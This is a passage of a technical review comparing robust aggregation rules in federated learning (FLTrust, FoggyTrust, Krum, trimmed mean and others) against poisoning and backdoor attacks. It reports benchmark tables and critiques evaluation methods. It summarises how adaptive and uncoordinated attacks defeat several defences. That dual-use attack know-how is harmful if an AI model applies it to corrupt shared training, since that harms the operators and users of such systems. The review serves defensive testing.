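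This calculation is idealised, and the Trim attack, which also raises some parameters and lowers others, did little harm in the tests. But another result in the paper supports the same conclusion. When the server applied only the copied update, the Krum attack and the scaled backdoor both raised the error on MNIST to 0.91, so the server must sometimes have selected a harmful update. The two attacks that the paper calls adaptive come from a 2019 paper, so nobody designed them to exploit this score.

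The convergence theorem does not settle whether honest clients with unusual data are kept, because it assumes that the server computes the artificial updates from clean data with the same distribution as the clients' data. The actual server has no such data and copies a client instead.

The claim that no new rules are needed is therefore too strong. FoundationFL's selection step is new, and the tests omit FLTrust and the method's closest competitors, NNM and bucketing. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a step before aggregation can greatly improve the median and the trimmed mean, which NNM's results also show. Both papers measure accuracy on a common test set, so neither shows whether the model improves for the clients with unusual data.

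### FoggyTrust: trust scores within groups

*FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) addresses the same problem for rules that use clean data. It assumes that clients differ widely overall but fall into groups with similar data, such as phone users in the same state. Each group has an intermediate server, called a fog node, with its own root dataset. The node runs FLTrust on its group's updates and sends the result to the central server, which averages the groups' results.

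In the example, suppose client 5 has its own group with a server update of (0, 1), and the other six clients share a group with a server update of (1, 0). The first group returns (0, 1) and the second returns (0.99, 0.08). The average weighted by number of clients is (0.85, 0.21), close to the honest mean of (0.80, 0.26). FLTrust with the single server update (1, 0) gave client 5 no weight.

For the main tests, Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, into ten groups of ten. Half of each client's images came from its group's main class. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. In the last column, the central server combines the groups with SCAFFOLD, a method that corrects for the way local training makes models diverge.

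| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust | FoggyTrust with SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 54 | 55 |
| Flipped labels | 53 | 50 | 51 |
| Designed for Krum | 32 | 48 | 49 |
| Designed for trimmed mean | 33 | 52 | 52 |
| Scaled backdoor | 50 | 52 | 56 |

FoggyTrust does much better than FLTrust under the two attacks that distort the direction of updates, but slightly worse under flipped labels. Rassou and Gonzalez suggest that wrongly trusting a few clients matters more in a group of ten than in a population of 100, because those clients make up more of the total. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the differences were small and neither method was consistently better.

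FoggyTrust had ten times as much clean data as FLTrust in the comparison, since each of its ten groups had 100 root examples while FLTrust had 100 in total. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 examples among the ten groups, FoggyTrust's accuracy on MNIST without an attack fell from 96% to 79%, below FLTrust's 95%. The FLTrust baseline is also weak on CIFAR-10, where it reached 53% without an attack. Rassou and Gonzalez could not reproduce the 82% reported in the original experiments.

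Rassou and Gonzalez also tried a more natural grouping, with wildlife photographs from three African reserves and ten clients per reserve. The attack designed for the trimmed mean lowered FLTrust's accuracy from 64% to 43%, but FoggyTrust's only from 65% to 60%. Plain FedAvg did best, both without an attack and under the two attacks tested. They attribute this to differences within each reserve, such as light, weather and camera position, which make trust scores unreliable even inside a group. Training lasted only 200 rounds, so the ranking might have changed with more training.

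FoggyTrust also requires knowing which group each client belongs to. The benchmark tests formed the groups from the clients' labels, which a real server cannot access. If clients chose their own group, attackers could all join the same one and take it over. FLTrust's rescaling would still limit the length of that group's result, but the central server would average it in with no further check.

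## Testing a rule against attacks fitted to it

Krum and the trimmed mean looked robust until Fang and colleagues designed attacks for them. A published result covers only the attacks that the researchers tried, on their data, so an operator should test a rule in simulation before real clients join:

1. Train with FedAvg and no attackers.
2. Train with the robust rule and no attackers.
3. Run standard attacks, such as flipped labels, reversed signs, Little is Enough and a scaled backdoor, against both FedAvg and the rule.
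4. Run attacks designed for the rule.
5. Repeat the attacks with different shares of malicious clients and different degrees of non-IID data.
6. Report the error on ordinary inputs and the success rate of backdoors separately.

The first run gives the accuracy the rule should preserve, and the second shows how much of it is lost under the rule. Without the second run, a rule that stops the model from learning can look robust. In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a server that capped the length of every update at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was only 12% without an attack, so attacks barely changed it.

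Running the standard attacks against FedAvg as well shows whether they do any harm. If an attack does not harm FedAvg, withstanding it is not evidence that another rule is robust.

The fourth step looks for weaknesses that standard attacks miss. The strength of an attack can matter as much as its type. In the seven-client example, Krum rejects two attackers who send (−4, 0) but returns their update if they send (0.8, −0.1). A tester can start with an attacker who knows the rule and every honest update. If the rule fails, a second run that limits the attacker to the malicious clients' own data shows whether a more realistic attacker could do the same damage. If the rule withstands the first attack, that attack may have been weak. The search for a better attack on FLTrust may also have been weak.

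The fifth step guards against sudden failure just outside the tested range. Yang and colleagues attacked a rule that keeps the set of n − f updates whose largest pairwise distance is smallest. On Fashion-MNIST, their backdoor succeeded on 1% of triggered images when 10% of the clients were malicious and on 99% when 20% were.

High accuracy on ordinary images doesn't rule out a backdoor. In one *ATR-Bench* test on MNIST, a model trained with the geometric median classified 99% of ordinary images correctly, yet the backdoor succeeded on 99% of triggered images. Testers should also measure how often a model trained without attackers gives the attacker's chosen answer on triggered images, because some may get that answer even without a backdoor.

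### Automating the test and taking the worst result

ByzFL, the software library by González and colleagues, automates much of this procedure. The user lists the rules, attacks, numbers of malicious clients and degrees of non-IID data in one configuration file, and the program trains a model for every combination. It includes versions of Little is Enough and a similar attack that are fitted to the rule by trying a range of strengths and using the one that moves the rule's output farthest from the honest mean.

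This search covers one round at a time, so it may miss an attack that does little damage per round but always pushes in the same direction. The listed attacks are all untargeted, so the user has to add backdoors. The listed rules include Multi-Krum, the medians, the trimmed mean and centred clipping, but not FLTrust, Zeno, ERR or LFR. An operator with clean data would have to program those four before comparing them with the others.

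ByzFL reports each rule's accuracy under the attack that reduced it most. *ATR-Bench* shows why this is better than relying on one attack. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with 40% of clients malicious. Plain averaging reached 67% without an attack. DnC uses a matrix decomposition to find abnormal updates, and FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates are suspiciously similar. Min-Sum is an attack that keeps malicious updates close to the honest ones.

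| Rule | Labels flipped to a paired class | Labels flipped to any class | Random noise | Min-Sum | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 66 | 62 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| DnC | 58 | 58 | 57 | 56 | 56 |
| FoolsGold | 57 | 59 | 33 | 10 | 10 |
| Multi-Krum | 47 | 46 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| Trimmed mean | 46 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 46 |

The geometric median is the best rule if the tester only flips labels, but close to the worst if the tester also adds noise. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect would prefer DnC, even though it is never the best rule under flipped labels.

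Like the figures for nearest-neighbour mixing, ByzFL's score uses the highest accuracy the model reached during training. Average accuracy over the last rounds is a safer measure, and *XFED* (Mouri et al.) uses the last 10% of rounds.

### The three families under the same attacks

Gong and colleagues compared the three families in 2023 while testing their own addition, AGRAMPLIFIER. Four of their seven datasets contained images (CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, and cat and dog photographs). The other three contained customer purchases, places that phone users visited, and hospital stays in Texas. Fifty clients took part in each round, 30% of them malicious, and the attack began at round 50 of 200. The attackers could see every honest update.

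The comparison used new distance-based rules rather than Krum or the median. Under these rules, the server scores each client by adding up the similarities between that client's update and those of its nearest neighbours, who must number more than half of all clients. It then keeps the clients with the highest scores. A combination of ERR and LFR represented the prediction-based family, and FLTrust the trust-bootstrapping family. FLTrust had 2,000 root examples on six of the datasets, twenty times as many as in its original tests.

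AGRAMPLIFIER reduces each update to its most prominent values before the server evaluates it. One version, AGRMP, arranges the values in a grid, divides the grid into small patches and keeps only the largest value in each patch. The other, AGRXAI, runs clean images through each client's model to find which parts of the last convolutional layer affect the output most, and keeps only the values belonging to those parts. With the distance-based and prediction-based rules, the server uses the reduced updates to decide which clients to accept, then averages the accepted clients' full updates. With FLTrust, it computes the trust scores from the reduced updates.

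On several datasets, the most damaging untargeted attack combined flipped labels with reversed gradients. The next table shows how much this attack lowered accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over a period of training. "Cosine" is the distance-based rule that uses cosine similarity, and "+ MP" means the server used AGRMP. A negative value means accuracy was higher under attack than without it.

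| Dataset | No defence | Cosine | + MP | ERR and LFR | + MP | FLTrust | + MP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| MNIST | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Cats and dogs | 28.5 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 7.2 | −3.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| Phone locations | 6.5 | 3.2 | −0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
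| Purchases | 33.8 | 14.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Hospital stays | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Average | 13.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Without amplification, ERR and LFR lost the least accuracy on average, and the other two families were about equal. But an attack cannot really raise accuracy by 3.3 points, so differences of this size may be chance. On MNIST, the attack hardly affected FedAvg, and both the cosine rule and FLTrust did worse than no defence.

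Gong and colleagues also ran an attack that they describe as optimised and adaptive. FedAvg lost only 1.1 points on average under this attack and never more than 3.2, so the robust rules' small losses under it are poor evidence of robustness.

The rules ranked differently against backdoors. Without a defence, the scaled backdoor succeeded on 94% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. ERR and LFR reduced this only to 50%, which is consistent with the difficulty of detecting a backdoor with clean validation examples. The cosine rule reduced it to 17% and FLTrust to 12%. AGRMP lowered the rate further, to 2.7% with ERR and LFR, 2.6% with the cosine rule and 9.9% with FLTrust. On the hospital data, however, AGRMP raised the success rate from 11% to 33% with the cosine rule and from 36% to 64% with FLTrust.

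The paper summarises the effect of amplification as relative improvements, averaged over each family.

| Family | Robustness | Fidelity | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based | 66% | 30% | 13% |
| Prediction-based | 36% | 47% | 8% |
| Trust bootstrapping | 18% | 19% | 12% |

These percentages can make small changes look large. Without an attack, the average accuracy loss was 0.4 points for the cosine rule, 1.0 for ERR and LFR, and 1.4 for FLTrust. AGRMP reduced these losses to 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. A 47% improvement in fidelity therefore amounts to about half a percentage point.

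One result may also inflate the robustness figure for distance-based rules. Under the combined attack on MNIST, a version that used Euclidean distance lost 86 points, compared with 0.7 for FedAvg, and amplification reduced the loss to 0.4. For four rules with AGRXAI, the scaled backdoor's success rates on MNIST match those on CIFAR-10 to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

AGRMP shortened aggregation on CIFAR-10 from 369 to 294 seconds on average, because the server had fewer values to process. AGRXAI took more than 2,100 seconds in every case, because the server has to run every client's model.

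Another test varied the class balance of the server's clean data on CIFAR-10 while the attackers reversed their gradients. When all the validation examples came from one class, ERR and LFR still reached 54% accuracy, compared with 58% with balanced examples. FLTrust fell to 10% when 40% of its root examples came from one class, recovered to 55% at 60%, and fell to 10% again at 80%. The recovery suggests that chance played a part, but FLTrust was clearly more sensitive to imbalance than ERR and LFR. An honest model still does fairly well when tested on examples of a single class, but training on them gives the server a misleading update direction.

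None of the attacks was designed to target amplification. AGRMP has an obvious weakness, because the server doesn't compare the smaller values in each patch but may still add them to the model. Until someone tests an attack that exploits this, the gains have been shown only against attackers who don't know about it.

### Attacks on newer defences

By 2024, newer defences had withstood the attacks that defeated Krum and the trimmed mean. Yang and colleagues attacked several of these defences, varying what the attackers knew. In the strongest version, malicious clients knew the server's rule and all the honest updates. In the weakest, they knew neither but could still work together and train on their own clean data.

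The next table gives backdoor success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent. FLAME shortens long updates, groups clients by the direction of their updates and averages the largest group. The minimum-diameter rule keeps the n − f updates that are closest to one another. In these tests of that rule, each client sends a running average of its gradients. The older attack splits a trigger among several clients.

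| Defence | Malicious clients | Older attack | New attack, least knowledge | New attack, most knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2% | 3 | 48 | 65 |
| FLAME | 20% | 27 | 63 | 79 |
| Minimum diameter | 5% | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| Minimum diameter | 20% | 5 | 80 | 81 |
| FLDetector | 5% | n/a | 25 | n/a |
| FLDetector | 20% | n/a | 84 | n/a |

Ordinary accuracy stayed within about two points of its no-attack level. A tester who used only the older attack would have concluded that FLAME was safe with 2% malicious clients. Keeping the rule secret also gave little protection, since with 20% malicious clients the attackers who knew least did nearly as much damage as those who knew most, at least against the minimum-diameter rule.

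An attack that uses more knowledge can be weaker. Yang and colleagues also attacked norm-bounding, which they call centred clipping. With a length limit of 10 and 2% malicious clients, attackers who knew the limit reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66% to 64%, while attackers who wrongly assumed a limit of 100 reduced accuracy to 10%. A test should therefore include several attacks and report the worst result, even when one attack was designed for the rule.

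### Attackers who do not coordinate

The attacks by Yang and colleagues assume that malicious clients work together. *XFED*, published by Mouri and colleagues in April 2026, removes this assumption. Each attacker sees only its own data and the models the server has sent it, does not know the aggregation rule, and never communicates with other attackers. Their updates can still point in the same direction because they all run the same program on the same global model.

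The paper tests the attack against FedAvg and nine robust rules, with 20% of the clients malicious. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on four of the paper's six datasets. Clipped clustering, SignGuard and FreqFed are newer filters that group updates or look for statistical differences between them.

| Rule | Purchases | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
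| FedAvg | 68 | 81 | 55 | 77 |
| Clipped clustering | 69 | 80 | 20 | 63 |
| SignGuard | 68 | 81 | 35 | 28 |
| FreqFed | 68 | 81 | 66 | 30 |
| FLAME | 53 | 79 | 68 | 68 |
| FoolsGold | 56 | 36 | 5 | 54 |
| Trimmed mean | 43 | 15 | 19 | 51 |
| Median | 36 | 12 | 18 | 26 |
| Multi-Krum | 17 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| FLTrust | 9 | 7 | 2 | 9 |

FLTrust withstood the attacks best, and Multi-Krum did best among the rules that need no clean data. Several newer filters did worse than the much older median, probably because they average the updates that pass the filter. A malicious update that passes therefore keeps much of its effect, whereas the median limits every client's influence on each parameter.

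On MNIST, Mouri and colleagues also varied the share of malicious clients from 1% to 30%. Clipped clustering, SignGuard, FoolsGold, FLAME and FreqFed already failed at 5%, while FLTrust still worked at 30%. FoolsGold did badly with few attackers, better with more, and badly again at high shares, so a test at a single share could have made it look either good or useless.

In the paper's tests, FLTrust lost at most 12 points across all datasets and seven attacks, but none of these attacks was designed for FLTrust. The attack of Fang and colleagues, which the paper adapts to each rule it targets, was run only against other rules. Without an attack, FLTrust reached only 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while FedAvg reached 87%. The comparison did not include ERR, LFR or Zeno, so it cannot show whether FLTrust uses clean data better than the prediction-based rules that did well in 2023.

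### Why FLTrust scored 11% in one benchmark

*ATR-Bench* (2025) reports very different results for FLTrust. The table shows FLTrust's percentage accuracy on MNIST for two degrees of non-IID data and two proportions of malicious clients.

| Attack | Less skew, 20% malicious | Less skew, 40% | More skew, 20% | More skew, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped to a paired class | 11.35 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 78.68 |
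| Labels flipped to any class | 11.35 | 70.09 | 11.35 | 67.29 |
| Random noise | 11.35 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 11.35 |
| Min-Sum | 61.57 | 12.99 | 11.35 | 11.35 |

In the original experiments, FLTrust reached about 94% accuracy on non-IID MNIST with 20% malicious clients. The models that scored 11.35% evidently learned nothing useful. A model that predicts "1" for every image gets exactly that accuracy, because 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images show the digit 1.

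The attacks alone probably don't explain these results. Under flipped labels, FLTrust did much better in three cases when the malicious share doubled from 20% to 40%, although a harmful attack should do more damage with more malicious clients. Random noise should be easy for FLTrust to handle, because in a large model a random vector is almost at right angles to the server update and gets a trust score close to zero.

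The root dataset is a more likely cause. The benchmark used SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, to compute the server update for a model of handwritten digits. In the original experiments, the root examples came from the same distribution as the clients' data. If the server trains on such different images, honest updates may also be almost at right angles to the server update. Noise would then receive about as much trust as honest updates, and the server would rescale both to the length of an update that has little to do with the task.

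Sageflow, which also uses clean data, kept between 85% and 99% accuracy on MNIST with the same photographs. It uses the photographs to measure the loss and uncertainty of each client's model, not to produce a reference direction. Its result fits those of Gong and colleagues, whose loss-based rule also tolerated poor clean data better than FLTrust did.

But the root data cannot explain all of the benchmark's results. Multi-Krum uses no clean data, yet when malicious clients flipped labels to any class, it scored about 10% with 20% of clients malicious and 92% with 40%. Something else in the benchmark, such as the way it divided the data or a programming error, may have made training unstable. FLTrust also scored between 93% and 98% on MNIST in the backdoor tests, where clients used a slightly different training method, so the benchmark's code can train a working model with FLTrust.

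A run of FLTrust without attackers would have helped separate these explanations, but the benchmark reports none. It measures damage by comparing each attacked model with one trained by plain averaging without an attack, which combines harm from the rule itself with harm from the attackers. The results are therefore weak evidence against FLTrust when the root data match the clients' data, but they are a good reason to test it carefully when the root data come from somewhere else.

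### How many malicious clients are realistic

Most of these tests assume that 20% or more of the clients are malicious, which in a system with a million phones means at least 200,000 compromised devices. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and others objected that deployed systems would face far fewer malicious clients. According to Mouri and colleagues, the paper argues that attackers could not coordinate so many devices without high costs and a risk of detection, and concludes that FedAvg alone protects real systems well enough.

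One reply is that the attacker can add fake clients instead of taking over real ones. Emulated phones are cheap, and an attacker would need 250,000 of them to make up 20% of a system with a million honest clients. In *XFED*, an existing attack with 20% fake clients lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 51 points, but Multi-Krum's by only 3 and FLTrust's by 6. An operator can make fake clients much harder to add by verifying that each client is a real device.

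Mouri and colleagues also reply that malware could infect many phones and each copy could attack without contacting the others, so the attacker would not need to coordinate them. This answers the objection about coordination but not the one about numbers, because even the 5% that defeated several defences would mean 50,000 infected phones out of a million. The malware examples the paper cites show that hidden infections happen, but not that anyone has used them to poison federated learning.

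A smaller share of malicious clients can still matter if the server uses FedAvg without limiting the length of updates, because one attacker in a round is enough to replace the model. If 50 of 50,000 clients (0.1%) are malicious and the server draws 500 each round, about 40% of rounds will contain at least one attacker. With a limit on length, a single attacker among 500 can do little in one round. The objection is therefore stronger against elaborate rules than against a simple limit on length.

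The argument that coordinated attacks are unrealistic is much weaker for small federations. Mouri and colleagues make this argument about hospitals and companies, because an attacker would have to break into several well-protected networks. But if only four hospitals take part, one compromised hospital makes up 25% of the clients and needs no accomplice, so testing with only 20% of clients compromised is not enough for such a group.
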